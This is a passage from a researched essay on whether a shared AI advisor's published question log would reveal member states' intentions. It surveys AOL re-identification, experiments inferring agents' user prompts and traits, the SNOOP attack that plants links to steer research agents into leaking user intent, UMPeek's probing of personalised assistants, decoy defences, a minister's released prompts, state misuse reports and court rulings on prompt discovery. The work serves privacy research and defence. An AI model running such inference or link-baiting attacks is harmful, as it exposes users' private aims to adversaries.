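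Anyone can hire a detective or a lawyer to file a request and so conceal who is asking. Members of a shared advisor would find this harder, because only members could question it. A member would have to ask through another member, which would see the question. An ally might agree to this occasionally, and the member could return the favour, but two states that regularly asked each other's questions would soon have few secrets from one another.

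### Removing the names

Members might still need intermediaries even if the advisor's log left out their names. The internet company AOL unintentionally provided the best-known test of this protection in August 2006, when it published about 20 million searches for researchers to use. About 650,000 customers had made the searches over three months. AOL replaced each customer's name with a number but kept each customer's searches together under that number.

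Within days of AOL publishing the search logs, Michael Barbaro and Tom Zeller of the New York Times identified user 4417749 as Thelma Arnold, a 62-year-old widow in Lilburn, Georgia. She had searched for landscapers in Lilburn, houses sold in a nearby neighbourhood, and several people surnamed Arnold. Together, these searches narrowed the 650,000 customers in the data to very few, though no single search identified her. AOL apologised and withdrew the data, but other people had already copied it.

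Masking failed on EDGAR because the Commission left most of each address in place. At AOL the searches themselves identified the user, so replacing her name with a better code would not have helped. Giving each search its own unrelated number would have made identifying her much harder, because the reporters could not have combined the clues. Even this might not protect a member of a shared advisor, because there would be only a few possible askers, and a single question that mentioned the northern refinery would identify the coastal state.

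Arnold's searches also show that a reader who knows who asked a question can easily be wrong about why. She had looked up hand tremors, bipolar disorder and the effects of nicotine. A stranger might have concluded that she was ill, but she told the reporters that she often researched medical conditions for her friends.

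## Experiments that infer purposes from queries to AI systems

The reporters who identified Thelma Arnold read her searches themselves. In recent experiments, language models do the reading, and the experimenters can check every guess because they know what the user asked and who the user was. Historians who study German questionnaires or KGB cables have no comparable record to check their inferences against.

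### Working out a question from a list of websites

A research agent is an AI system that searches the web to answer a question and writes a report on what it finds. Jeong, Teymoorianfard and colleagues studied agents that run on the user's own computer, which people may prefer for confidential work (*Network-Level Prompt and Trait Leakage in Local Research Agents*, 2025). These agents still have to visit websites, typically 70 to 140 for one question. An internet provider or an employer can see which sites the agent visits and when, although encryption hides the pages themselves.

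An observer in this position can work out a user's question without having any of that user's earlier questions. It first runs its own copy of a research agent on questions from public collections and records which sites the agent visits for each. It then shows a language model five of these questions with their lists of sites, adds the list it intercepted from the user, and asks the model to write the question that led to it.

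Jeong and colleagues wanted to count a guess as successful if it would lead an agent to do the same job, even if it was worded differently. They broke each question into an aim (such as comparing), a kind of source (such as visa rules) and a subject (such as Italy). GPT-4, an OpenAI language model, then scored from 0 to 1 how well each part of the guess matched the original, and whether any difference in detail was small enough to ignore. By this standard, a question about how work visas differ across southern Europe is a good guess when the original compares Italy's and Spain's visas for digital nomads.

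In the main test, the average mark was 0.77 for the aim and 0.735 for the kind of source. The paper's claim that the attack recovers over 73% of a prompt's "functional and domain knowledge" is based on these two marks. The mark for the subject was only 0.52, and when a language model rated how similar the two questions were, the average was 0.415. The observer could usually tell what sort of help the user wanted, but was much worse at identifying the subject. A rival state would gain little from learning that somebody is comparing two ports if it didn't know which ports.

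A fairly uninformed guess scores well above zero, so the marks are also not percentages of content recovered. When the observer saw only 2% of the sites, perhaps one or two of them, it still scored 0.345 for the aim and 0.41 for the kind of source.

The tests used only 20 questions from each of three collections, and the main result comes from one collection and one agent. The scores for aim and source fell to about 0.6 on questions from another collection, and two other agents revealed less than the first. With so few questions, small differences between results mean little.

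Hiding 40% of the sites from the observer made almost no difference to the marks for aim and source, because the agents visited many sites that gave the observer much the same information. Adding the exact time of each visit didn't consistently improve the marks. The timing of questions to an advisor could still be informative, since these times showed only the gaps between visits within a single piece of research and couldn't be used to link a question to an outside event, such as a troop movement the day before.

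This attack matters more under the rule that keeps questions and answers confidential than under questions-only publication, where nobody would need it because the log would contain the questions. A member's staff would probably research a subject on ordinary systems before and after consulting the advisor, and a rival watching their internet traffic could learn roughly what they were asking.

### From the questions to the person asking

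In their other experiment, Jeong and colleagues tried to infer facts about the asker, which is closer to what readers of a published log would do. They took 50 fictional people from a public collection that describes each person by 32 traits, including age, job, politics and habits. For each person, they picked five traits and had a language model write 21 to 35 questions that stated or hinted at them, spread over seven sessions to represent a week. An agent researched the questions, and another language model guessed all 32 traits from the sites the agent had visited. They used three of the people as examples for the guessing model and tested it on 35 others.

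After seven sessions, the model typically scored above 0.7 on 12 to 14 of a person's traits. The figure of 19 in the paper's summary is the maximum. After three sessions, the model scored that high on only six to ten traits for most people.

Some of the highest scores are less impressive than they look. The model scored 0.98 on health insurance and 0.90 on whether the person was a military veteran. If the fictional people resembled the American population, someone who assumed that everybody had insurance and nobody was a veteran would also have scored well. The score of 0.88 on employment status is better evidence of skill because that trait has more possible values. The model's confidence was usually very high on demographic traits such as age and income, yet its average score on them was about 0.45. A human analyst reading a rival's questions could easily be overconfident in the same way.

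The experiment probably exaggerates how much ordinary questions reveal, because a language model wrote its questions to bring out particular traits. Thelma Arnold looked up bipolar disorder for her friends, but the experiment includes questions asked on a friend's behalf only if the language model happened to write them. However, the guessing model often scored above 0.5 on traits that the questions were not written to reveal, so it did not depend entirely on deliberate clues.

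### Making an agent choose

An observer can learn more by giving the agent a choice. *Actions Speak Louder than Words* (Liang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) presents SNOOP, a system that works rather like a game of twenty questions. The attacker plants a link on a web page the agent is likely to read. The link leads to the attacker's own site, which offers several references, and the agent follows the one most relevant to its task.

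In one example, a user wants to know why influenza can be deadlier than COVID-19 among children. SNOOP first offers the agent a reference on clinical outcomes and another on biological mechanisms, and the agent picks the one on mechanisms. SNOOP then offers a choice between immune response and how the disease develops, and the agent picks immune response. The attacker now knows part of what the user wants, although the agent has sent the attacker no private text.

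Liang and colleagues tested SNOOP on four agents, each with three language models, using 500 questions from the StackExchange websites and 378 turns of conversation based on 26 user profiles. They measured success by F1, a score from 0 to 1 that falls when an observer misses true items or adds false ones. SNOOP averaged 0.89 for identifying the concepts in the StackExchange questions and 0.80 for identifying facts about the users in the conversations, with about six rounds of choices per question. These averages exclude the 6% of StackExchange questions and 17% of conversation turns in which the agent never responded to the bait.

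As a control, Liang and colleagues replaced one agent's choices with random ones and kept everything else the same. The score on StackExchange concepts fell from 0.81 to 0.10, so the information came from the choices and not from a language model's ability to guess plausibly. Most experiments on inferring intentions would benefit from a control like this.

SNOOP was worse at inferring the purpose of a question than its topic, even though purpose here meant only whether the user mainly wanted to identify, explain, compare, assess, recommend or quantify something. It was right 70% of the time for StackExchange questions and 65% of the time in the conversations.

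The attacker also had trouble telling similar options apart. In a preliminary test with four clearly different options, it identified what the agent was looking for 94% of the time. With four overlapping options this fell to 62%, and with sixteen to 13%. The hostile and innocent explanations of the coastal state's questions overlap similarly, because a planner and a safety inspector would both want to know about fog.

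Members of a shared advisor could provoke each other's questions, though they couldn't plant links in them. A state could announce an exercise near the strait and then read what its neighbour asked. MI5 did something similar when it fed the Abwehr rumours of troops in Scotland. If the questions were published, every member could use this method. The neighbour would have trouble telling a real exercise from one staged to prompt its questions.

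### Preferences and predictions

Many AI assistants now keep a summary of what they have learned about a user and deal with other people on that user's behalf. *Inferring Hidden User Models from the Behavior of Personalized LLM Agents* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an outsider could use ordinary requests to work out what such a summary contained. For example, an outsider might ask for a restaurant without mentioning diet, and the assistant might recommend vegetarian places. The user may be vegetarian, but the recommendation could also be a coincidence, so the outsider then asks the assistant to arrange catering, again without mentioning diet, and sees whether it chooses vegetarian food.

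Li and colleagues' system, UMPeek, accepts a claim about the user only if it explains a choice that the request left open and no later choice contradicts it. Under the same rule, readers of the advisor's log would ignore a ministry's compulsory quarterly question about grain stocks, just as UMPeek ignores a vegetarian menu that the outsider asked for.

With up to 16 follow-up requests, UMPeek scored an F1 of 0.62 for recovering facts about users, compared with 0.10 for the best of seven earlier methods. The choice of requests mattered more than their number. On a smaller set of cases, a fixed list of about 15 requests scored 0.28, while UMPeek scored 0.65 with about the same number by adapting each request to the information already collected. Someone who only reads a log can't make follow-up requests and has to wait for an informative question from the asker.

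Li and colleagues also tested whether the recovered facts predicted what the assistant would do in three further tasks. Of all these experiments, this test comes closest to predicting a member's next move, and the score was 0.29 out of 1. On a set of long conversations, UMPeek scored about 0.8 at recovering facts but still only about 0.28 at prediction. A reader might similarly form an accurate picture of a government's worries and still not know what it will do about them, because most of those worries are irrelevant to any particular decision.

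### Why useful questions give the most away

*Cycle-Consistent Search* gives a reason to doubt that a member could hide a large question by dividing it into small ones. In that paper, An, Yuan and colleagues (2026) trained research agents by rewarding them when a second language model could reconstruct the user's question from the record of the search. They reasoned that a search that collects the right evidence must preserve what the user wanted to know.

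One of their examples is an agent that looks up the architect of the Burj Khalifa, then where Adrian Smith was born, and finally the population of Chicago. Anyone reading these three searches can tell that the user wanted the population of the architect's birthplace. The later searches also reveal the earlier answers, that the architect was Smith and that he was born in Chicago.

The searches revealed so much about the user's question that they interfered with the training. An agent could earn its reward by copying the question into a search, whether or not it found anything useful. An and colleagues therefore deleted the final answer from the record and replaced names in the searches with labels such as "location". Agents trained this way averaged 60.6% accuracy across seven sets of questions, compared with 54.5% when the names stayed in. Agents trained with the correct answers averaged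 60.1%, and the two methods also produced similar accuracy with two other language models.

The second language model saw both the searches and their results, but readers wouldn't have the results under questions-only publication. The percentages also measure how well the agents answered, not how often anyone rebuilt a question correctly. Still, the training worked because searches that reveal the question also tend to answer it. A member that made its small questions vague enough to hide the large one would probably get less useful answers.

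### What decoys and mixing achieve

Jeong and colleagues also considered having the agent visit fewer sites, and they tested decoys. For each real question, a language model wrote others in the same general area, and the agent researched them all at once. For example, it might research a question about recognising depression in a friend alongside one comparing yoga with meditation for better sleep. The table gives the observer's scores in the main test.

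| Protection | Aim | Kind of source | Subject | Overall similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.770 | 0.735 | 0.520 | 0.415 |
| One decoy | 0.610 | 0.615 | 0.420 | 0.190 |
| Five decoys | 0.565 | 0.590 | 0.395 | 0.175 |
| A tenth of the sites | 0.610 | 0.555 | 0.395 | 0.225 |

Jeong and colleagues report an average reduction of 29%, which matches the effect of five decoys averaged across all six of their scores. The overall similarity rating fell by 58%, while the other five scores fell by 20% to 27%. A single decoy reduced the scores by 24% on average, so the other four added little, although each required another full piece of research.

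Visiting a tenth of the sites protected the user about as well as one decoy, and it saved work instead of adding to it. A language model gave the resulting reports nearly the same ratings as before. The nearest equivalent for a shared advisor would be asking one well-prepared question instead of a string of follow-ups, which should be easier with a superhuman advisor than with a web search.

The decoys may have hidden the real question better than the marks suggest, because they stayed close to its subject and an observer who mistook a decoy for it still got some credit. In a published log, each decoy would appear as a separate question, and a reader who couldn't tell the real question from five decoys would have a one in six chance of picking it. But the decoys would have to be questions the member might really ask, for the reasons given earlier in the minehunter arithmetic. All six questions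 might also concern the same strait.

The protection Liang and colleagues propose against SNOOP works on a similar principle. The agent downloads everything a page links to, then chooses among the downloads privately, on the user's computer. This cut SNOOP's score on StackExchange questions from 0.89 to 0.39. The attacker still found 91% of the true concepts, but 71% of the concepts it reported were now false. The agent had to download about four times as many pages. A user of a shared advisor could do the same by asking for a broad survey of shipping in the region and privately reading only the two pages needed, though the answer would be much longer.

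Decoys cost less if many people share them. *SharedRequest* (Mai, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that separates the general instruction in a prompt from the private detail, such as "Britain" in a request for recommended restaurants in Britain. An intermediary collects requests with the same instruction, adds versions with other plausible details, shuffles them and sends them to the AI company. The company can't tell which details are real, and the intermediary can't read them because the users have encrypted them. Mai and colleagues report that answers were over 20% more useful than with earlier methods that altered each prompt separately, and that sharing made queries up to five times cheaper.

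The savings depend on many users sending the same instruction at about the same time. That will happen with ChatGPT, which Mai and colleagues point out handles more than a billion queries a day, but it would hardly ever happen among a dozen states sharing an advisor. The states would also need an intermediary that no member could persuade to share information with the advisor's operator, since the basic design assumes that the two don't collude.

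Even when the system works perfectly, the general instruction stays readable. The coastal state could hide which strait it was asking about among five others, but every reader would see that some member wanted to know when fog would cover a shipping lane.

### Removing the asker and keeping the purpose

Another approach is to rewrite the text so that it no longer points to its author. *You Only Anonymize What Is Not Intent-Relevant* (Shen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) presents IntentAnony, a system for doing this. It infers the writer's aim, such as sharing information or expressing an opinion, and traces the clues that could reveal each personal trait to a reader. It then removes or blurs the clues that the aim doesn't require.

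They tested it on two sets of posts in the style of the discussion site Reddit, not on questions to an AI. In the first set, a language model inferred the writers' traits correctly 65% of the time from the original posts and 35% of the time from the rewritten ones. In the second set, its accuracy fell from 61% to 41%. The rewritten posts kept nearly all their meaning, with scores of 0.96 and 0.98 out of 1. The drop in accuracy varied widely by trait. In the first set, accuracy on the writer's location fell from 59% to 10%, while accuracy on income stayed at about 74%.

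Questions to an advisor should be well suited to this treatment, because the advisor needs to know what a member wants but often doesn't need to know which member is asking. The coastal state asked how rationing could stretch 41 days of diesel to 90. It could have asked how rationing might make a country's diesel last 2.2 times as long, and received nearly as good an answer without disclosing its stocks. But it could not have left rationing out of the question and still received a useful answer. A member can therefore remove its identity from a question more easily than it can remove the task it wants done.

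A member state can also leave out its reason for asking. The advisor can list the foggiest weeks of spring without knowing whether the state fears a collision or wants cover for an attack. But the state can't hide its plan if it wants advice on the plan itself. To learn whether staging an incident in the strait would work, it would have to describe the incident.

The experiments give this argument only modest support. SharedRequest and IntentAnony are both designed to keep the task readable, so neither measures how hard the task would be to hide. Jeong and colleagues tested decoys against both kinds of inference, and identity was no easier to protect. One decoy per question lowered the observer's score by 21% for aim and 16% for source. The median score for personal traits fell by 24% for work-related traits, 8% for demographic traits and not at all for habits. The comparison is rough, because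 the observer inferred traits from a week of questions but a task from only one.

### Organisations that know they are watched

In all these experiments, the observer had to infer a topic, a trait or a preference, never what an organisation meant to do next, and many of the users were fictional. The companies in Gurung and colleagues' *MosaicLeaks* are a little closer to a state with secrets, but the adversary was looking for facts in their documents, not their strategy. Li and colleagues mention recent work that infers negotiators' private constraints from how they interact. This is closer still, because negotiators have opposing interests and usually know that the other side is studying them.

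The users in these tests also asked the same questions they would have asked unobserved. At most, a program added decoys or removed clues by a fixed method. A foreign ministry would do more. It could move sensitive questions to another system, ask them months early, or ask about a crisis it had no intention of causing. It would also learn from its rivals' reactions which of these tricks had worked.

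Researchers could test this without a superhuman advisor. Several teams, each with a secret plan and access to an ordinary AI system, could play a long crisis game. Only some groups of teams would see each other's questions. Some teams should have no hostile plan, so that the experiment measures false alarms as well as correct inferences. The teams that see others' questions would have to write down the probability of each possible move before anyone made it.

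## Real prompts from officials, state-linked users and litigants

In March 2025 the British government released seven questions that Peter Kyle, then secretary of state for science, innovation and technology, had asked ChatGPT. As a cabinet minister, he had real decisions to make, unlike the invented users in many experiments. Other real prompts have become public because AI companies described accounts they had banned, or because one side in a court case wanted to read what the other had typed.

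### A minister's seven questions

In January 2025 the magazine New Scientist asked for Kyle's whole ChatGPT history under the UK's Freedom of Information Act, and his department refused the following month. According to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Export of Peter Kyle's ChatGPT history* (2025), the history mixed personal and official conversations, and only the official ones counted as government information. Separating them in the exported data file would have cost more than the department's limit of £600, or 24 hours of work. The department suggested that the magazine instead request a plain-text copy of what Kyle had asked as secretary of state, which it did the same day.

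The seven questions appear with ChatGPT's answers in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Plain text copy of Peter Kyle's ChatGPT history* (2025). Kyle asked which podcasts would help him reach a wide audience, and then which of those had the most listeners. He asked why small and medium-sized British businesses were so slow to adopt AI. He asked what digital inclusion means, and then asked for its definition. Finally, he asked for an explanation of antimatter for someone without a scientific background and a succinct way to explain quantum.

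A foreign government would learn almost nothing from these questions. None of them concerns a negotiation, a secret policy or a national weakness. They show that Kyle wanted publicity, thought businesses were slow to adopt AI, and expected to talk about some technical subjects, all of which was public or easy to guess. The government had published a plan to speed up the use of AI that January, and the department published one on digital inclusion in late February. A lobbyist selling software to small firms could have used the question about slow adoption to open a meeting with Kyle, but the January plan would have worked just as well.

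Even harmless questions like these are ambiguous. Kyle may not have known what antimatter was, or he may have known and wanted simple words for an audience. The New World's *Will this stop politicians from using AI?* reports that he was ridiculed for looking up basic terms, and adds that a technology minister could reasonably have been trying out the technology. In *Tips on prompting ChatGPT for UK technology secretary Peter Kyle* (2025), the programmer Simon Willison instead judged how well Kyle wrote his prompts.

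The department also released the answers, so readers can check inferences drawn from the questions alone. Kyle asked twice about digital inclusion. The first answer included a list of five elements and the second was a single paragraph, so he may have wanted something short enough to say aloud. Someone who saw only the questions might have concluded that he doubted the first answer. The first question also begins by naming his office, so deleting his name from the record would not have hidden his identity.

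The record is a weak test of what a minister's questions to a shared advisor would reveal. It omits conversations the department classed as personal and has no dates or times to match against events. Kyle also had little reason to expect publication, because ministers' search histories had stayed private and New Scientist believed its request was the first of its kind. He could therefore ask frankly, but he seems to have asked ChatGPT about nothing very important. A minister with a superhuman advisor would have more reason to ask about serious subjects.

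There is little evidence on whether officials changed their habits afterwards. Someone soon requested the official ChatGPT conversations of all the ministers in Kyle's department since July 2024. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology replied in *ChatGPT history of ministers in DSIT* (2025) that the other ministers had not used ChatGPT officially, and it referred the requester to the existing release for Kyle's conversations. The reply covered only ChatGPT, so ministers could have been using another AI system. The Scottish Government said it had sent its officials and ministers no new guidance after the New Scientist story because it already had guidance on such tools.

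Other reactions were predictions. City AM's *Tech secretary Peter Kyle asks ChatGPT about UK businesses, AI and podcasts* quoted a data expert who thought the release could set a precedent across government. The Law Society of Ireland's *FOI act could cover use of AI tools* (2025) carried advice from Irish lawyers, who thought officials' conversations with AI could fall under Irish law as well and urged public bodies to manage their use of AI carefully. The New World expected that the government would find it harder to persuade public servants to use AI at all. Checking whether any of this happened would require comparing what officials asked before and after March 2025.

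### Prompts from state-linked accounts

AI companies see prompts far more sensitive than Kyle's. When they find an account breaking their rules, they can read its conversations, ban it and publish a report. Their investigators see the questions, the answers and account details, which is more than a member would see under questions-only publication.

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes someone linked to Chinese law enforcement who asked ChatGPT to help plan a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister. The request itself disclosed the target and the kind of action, so OpenAI didn't have to infer them. ChatGPT refused. Axios' *Chinese law enforcement tried using ChatGPT to discredit Japan's PM, OpenAI says* (2026) reports that the user came back a few weeks later to edit a status report, which suggested that the campaign had gone ahead, probably with Chinese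 AI models running on the group's own computers. OpenAI found hashtags from the status report in public posts on three platforms.

The same user had ChatGPT edit other status reports, which described an effort that used at least hundreds of staff and thousands of fake accounts to silence critics of China at home and abroad. OpenAI then searched public websites and found activity consistent with some of the tactics in these reports. That supports part of what the reports described but doesn't confirm the numbers of staff or fake accounts. The reports were apparently meant for the user's superiors, and staff have reason to make their work sound impressive.

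OpenAI learned mostly from documents the user had pasted in, and very little from the user's questions. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes a similar lapse, in which accounts running an influence campaign revealed their own security concerns in work reports they asked ChatGPT to polish. A rule for publishing members' questions would therefore have to specify whether attached documents counted as part of the question. If they did, a member that asked for help improving a memorandum would have to publish it.

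In a second case, the prompts revealed a gap in the users' abilities. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes operators who wrote to ChatGPT in Russian and asked for social media comments, mostly in English. They told it to remove any linguistic clues that they were Russian, which showed OpenAI both where they came from and that they didn't trust their own English. Public evidence confirmed that their English was weak. One of their channels, which posed as an American news outlet, had a profile in clumsy English, and an article on their website used a Slavic word for "traffic light" as the name of a German governing coalition.

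The prompts showed only part of this campaign. The operators used ChatGPT mainly to promote a supposed research institute based in Israel, and they produced the institute's website without it. The prompts led investigators to the institute, but OpenAI had to examine the website to discover that 34 of 36 sampled articles had been copied from elsewhere. It still could not say how the operators in Russia were connected to a few real people in Israel who seemed to have represented the institute.

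An instruction to leave something out can also be informative, even when the reason for it is unclear. OpenAI describes a China-linked campaign against American tariffs whose operators asked for images of President Trump and specified that China's leader, Xi Jinping, should not appear. The target is obvious from the prompt, but the operators may have excluded Xi to hide where the images came from, or they may have thought it unwise for anyone in China to make a cartoon of him.

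State-linked users of Anthropic's Claude revealed that they were short of labour. *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* (Axios, 2026) reports that a Chinese state security bureau wrote an internal manual on using AI for surveillance, and that other officials used Claude to automate daily intelligence reports and search surveillance databases. Jacob Klein, who runs threat intelligence at Anthropic, told Axios that AI was making surveillance cheaper and more efficient without fundamentally changing whom governments watched. If he is right, these prompts reveal more about how governments carry out surveillance than about new targets. Anthropic also banned an account that was building a commercial system, not yet in operation, to spy on people in Iran and the Persian Gulf. Questions-only publication is supposed to provide this kind of early warning.

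Prompts can identify a user more easily than they reveal a purpose. OpenAI's February report describes accounts whose users asked about Americans, online forums and the locations of federal buildings. They drafted emails from a company supposedly based in Hong Kong, but they wrote their prompts in the simplified characters used in mainland China and worked mostly during mainland business hours, so OpenAI concluded that they were probably on the mainland. It was more tentative about the emails, which it said resembled attempts to manipulate the recipients.

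Google's reports draw on a wider range of evidence. In late 2025, government-backed hackers used AI to gather information about potential targets and research known software flaws, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Nation-State Hackers Embrace Gemini AI for Malicious Campaigns, Google Finds* (2026). A hacker who asks about a particular company has probably named a target. But a finding in Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) may not have come from anyone's prompts, because the report combines evidence from Gemini, Google's AI model, with the group's own research and break-in investigations conducted by Mandiant, Google's security firm.

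A single company's records also show only part of what a user is doing. In the cases covered by Axios' *Foreign adversaries are using multiple AI tools to power hacks* (2025), users typically planned with ChatGPT and carried out their plans with other models. The planning is more useful for studying intentions, but a reader who saw only ChatGPT's refusal to help against Japan's prime minister might have assumed that the user had given up.

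These users were probably less careful than members who knew that rivals were reading. The Russian operators did hide their location, but they would have needed to even if they never expected anyone to read their prompts, because OpenAI blocks users in Russia.

The companies choose which cases to publish. Anthropic (2026) studied 832 accounts that it had banned over a year for malicious cyber activity, and OpenAI's February report contains seven case studies. In its *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026* (2026), Anthropic says it hopes to help other developers recognise similar misuse and to show governments how threats develop. That seems sincere, but describing a plot it stopped also makes a company look vigilant. WDBO (2026) notes that Anthropic planned to sell shares to the public that autumn, and that one of its researchers had resigned two days before the report with a warning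 about the industry's conduct.

Mistaken suspicions are less likely than correct ones to become public, as with captured intelligence lists. Even Anthropic's 832 accounts don't correct for this, because all belonged to people it had already decided to ban.

### Whether prompts reveal legal strategy

In American lawsuits, each side can usually make the other hand over relevant documents, a process called discovery. The work-product doctrine makes an exception for material prepared for litigation. It gives some protection to facts a lawyer has gathered and much more to the lawyer's mental impressions, opinions and theories, which courts call opinion work product. Attorney-client privilege is a separate rule that protects confidential communications between lawyers and clients.

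Lawyers' questions could reveal their strategy before they used AI. Security Boulevard's *Perry Machine and the Case of the Privileged Prompt* (2026) points out that searches in a legal database can show which theories a lawyer is considering and which facts worry the lawyer. Courts did not hold that lawyers gave up their protection merely by running these searches on another company's system.

*Tremblay v. OpenAI* raised the question of whether litigants must hand over their prompts to the other side. A group of writers claimed that OpenAI had trained ChatGPT on their books without permission. Their lawyers tested ChatGPT before suing and included some of the results in the complaint. According to Bloomberg Law, OpenAI called these results cherry-picked. It asked for all the tests, including those that didn't support the writers' claims. In June 2024 Magistrate Judge Robert Illman ordered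 the writers to hand them over. He thought the tests were closer to bare facts than to opinions, and that the writers had given up protection by using so many of them in the complaint.

The authors had argued that OpenAI could run its own tests. According to the Washington Legal Foundation's *Uncharted Waters* (2025), Illman replied that nobody could repeat the authors' tests without the exact prompts and account settings. Unlike OpenAI, a member that read another's published question would have the exact wording.

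District Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín overruled Illman that August. In passages reproduced in eDiscovery Today's *Motion for Relief in Prompts and Outputs Production Order Granted* (2024), she described the prompts as "queries crafted by counsel" that contained the lawyers' opinions about how to interrogate ChatGPT. She also found that OpenAI had not shown a compelling need for them. Her reasoning comes close to the claim about a shared advisor, since she treated the choice and wording of questions as evidence of what the askers were thinking.

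On 10 February 2026, two federal courts reached opposite results in cases about people who had used AI without a lawyer's direction. In one case, Bradley Heppner, a company executive, had pleaded not guilty to charges of defrauding investors of more than $150 million. The FBI had seized about 31 documents recording his exchanges with Claude. His lawyers said he had prepared the documents after learning he was under investigation, and that the documents outlined a defence strategy and arguments he might make about the facts and the law.

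In *United States v. Heppner*, Rakoff (2026) ruled that prosecutors could read the documents recording Heppner's exchanges with Claude. He did not deny that they revealed Heppner's thinking, but he held that the work-product doctrine did not cover them, because it exists to protect lawyers' thinking and Heppner had written to Claude on his own initiative. Attorney-client privilege did not apply either, partly because Claude is not a lawyer and partly because Anthropic's privacy policy allowed the company to share users' conversations with others, including government authorities.

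In the other case, Sohyon Warner was suing the company Gilbarco without a lawyer, and Gilbarco asked for everything about her use of AI in the lawsuit. Patti (2026), in *Warner v. Gilbarco*, refused because the request was late and irrelevant. He added that the doctrine would have protected the material anyway, since it covers what a party prepares for herself. In his view, she would lose that protection only by disclosing the material to an adversary or in a way likely to get it to one. He also refused Warner's request for the company's internal investigation reports, and observed that each side wanted the other's thought processes while protecting its own.

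Several courts have since ruled on similar requests:

| Case | Who wrote the prompts | What the court did |
|---|---|---|
| *Tremblay v. OpenAI*, August 2024 | The authors' lawyers | Refused disclosure |
| *Warner v. Gilbarco*, February 2026 | A plaintiff without a lawyer | Refused disclosure |
| *United States v. Heppner*, February 2026 | A defendant acting without his lawyers' direction | Let prosecutors read them |
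| *Morgan v. V2X*, March 2026 | A party without a lawyer | Protected the party's AI use, but not the name of the tool |
| *Assini v. Hayward*, June 2026 | A defendant without a lawyer | Blocked a subpoena to OpenAI |
| Texas Business Court, June 2026 | A plaintiff who was not a lawyer | Protected the conversations, but not the materials shared with ChatGPT |

Courts disagree mainly about whose thinking deserves protection. Haynes Boone's *Work Product Protection Can Extend to a Litigant's AI Conversations* (2026) traces the disagreement to a difference between rules that cover a party's own preparation and rules that cover only a lawyer's. The judge in *Morgan* avoided the conflict by reasoning that someone without a lawyer is both party and advocate, according to EDRM's *Important A.I. Work Product and Protective Order Decision* (2026). The Texas court went further and rejected Rakoff's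 reasoning, as Foley & Lardner's *Texas Business Court Weighs in on Discoverability of AI Prompts* (2026) explains. But it ordered the plaintiff to disclose the materials he had shared with ChatGPT, according to Spencer Fane's *Courts Begin Shielding AI Prompts and Outputs from Discovery*.

Rakoff relied on the AI company's storage of prompts when he rejected attorney-client privilege, which requires confidentiality. Above the Law criticised Patti for overlooking that storage, but Patti was applying the work-product doctrine, which can survive disclosure to an outsider who is not an adversary. Under questions-only publication, rivals would read every question, so the members would fail even Patti's more generous test.

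These rulings show that judges treat prompts as evidence of what someone is thinking, but none of the judges had to decide whether an opponent would interpret the prompts correctly. A lawyer may ask about a weak argument only to rule it out. Heppner's lawyers conceded that his documents later affected their strategy but did not reflect it when he wrote them. A prosecutor who read the documents at that time and took them for the defence's plan would have been wrong.

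## Publishing the questions and withholding the answers

Courts decide case by case who may read a litigant's questions, whereas clinical trial registers apply a general rule to researchers. A register entry states what the researchers plan to test before anyone knows the result, so the public can read the question but not the answer while the trial runs.

### What drug companies wanted to keep back

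Pressure for trial registers grew in 2004, after it emerged that the public had never seen some trial data on the harm certain antidepressants could do to children. Editors of medical journals then announced that they would not publish a trial unless its researchers had registered it (Krleža-Jerić, 2005, *Clinical Trial Registration*). A company that has to announce every trial beforehand can't easily hide the ones that turn out badly.

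In April 2005 a World Health Organization (WHO) consultation settled on 20 items for each trial registry entry. The drug industry objected to publishing five of them for some trials: the scientific title, the treatment, the number of participants, the main outcome and the key secondary outcomes. It proposed publishing these items later or keeping them in a closed database that only the WHO or journal editors could see. Krleža-Jerić illustrated the effect with an imaginary breast cancer trial. A reader would learn the disease, the type of study, who could join and whether it was still recruiting, but not which drug the researchers were testing or what they would count as success.

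The industry made a commercial version of the claim that questions to the advisor reveal something about those who ask them. BIO (2005), an association of more than 1,000 biotechnology companies and other bodies, warned the WHO that the five items could "signal to competitors what research the sponsor is targeting". A rival might then copy a whole research programme. BIO also feared that an entry might count as prior publication and so prevent a later patent.

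The WHO rejected any delay in disclosure on 19 May 2006. Fleck's *No delayed disclosure for registration of clinical trials* reports its conclusion that only immediate disclosure would ensure transparency and meet researchers' ethical duties to participants. Davina Ghersi, a researcher at the University of Sydney cited in Humphreys's *Clinical trials initiative*, pointed out that none of the objectors had given a concrete example of a trial or sponsor harmed by full disclosure. Even GlaxoSmithKline's head of research policy expected early disclosure to make a company lose a patent or give away a new method only "in rare circumstances".

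The lack of examples counts only slightly against the companies. A company that lost its lead could seldom prove that a rival had taken the idea from a register. Companies had also kept many entries vague. Cancer World (2017) reports that in May 2005, 120 of Merck's 132 entries used a phrase such as "investigational drug" instead of the drug's name. Under pressure from the journal editors, Merck named the drug in all 52 of its new entries by October. Drugs typically take more than a decade to develop, so few copied programmes could have come to light by the following May.

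Later research looked at what changed after a 2007 US law required companies to publish detailed results for many trials. Before that, rivals could generally see that a trial had started or stopped but not what it had found. According to NEOMA, a French business school, a halted trial used to encourage other companies to start more trials, whereas now companies mainly learn from one another's experience. The researchers found that companies suspended more of their own projects after the law and started fewer new ones. Perhaps rivals had seen a halted trial as a gap in the market, and began to take it as a warning once they could see why it had stopped.

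If only the questions were published, members sharing an advisor could make the same mistake. They would see that a rival had asked about a new kind of reactor, but not that the advisor had called it hopeless, and some might start their own reactor programmes. However, the research on the 2007 law can't show how much the original entries revealed, because the law changed whether answers were published.

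Companies also change what they disclose in response to competition. Informa Connect's *Competition shapes how sponsors comply with trial disclosure rules* (2025) describes a study in which competition led companies to comply faster but also to make bigger changes to their trials' stated objectives. In *Information Disclosure and Competitive Dynamics*, the approval of a competitor's drug made a company 13% less likely to report its own trial results. A log of questions would at least keep members from changing a question's wording after asking it, though they could still choose that wording with rivals in mind.

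The WHO's ethical argument doesn't carry over to the advisor, because a government that asks about its own diesel has no duty to its rivals comparable to a researcher's duty to a patient. The method of enforcement does carry over. Journal editors could make companies fill in the entries because companies wanted to publish in their journals, and whoever ran the advisor could likewise refuse to answer any question that the asker would not disclose.

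### Two offices that work for Congress

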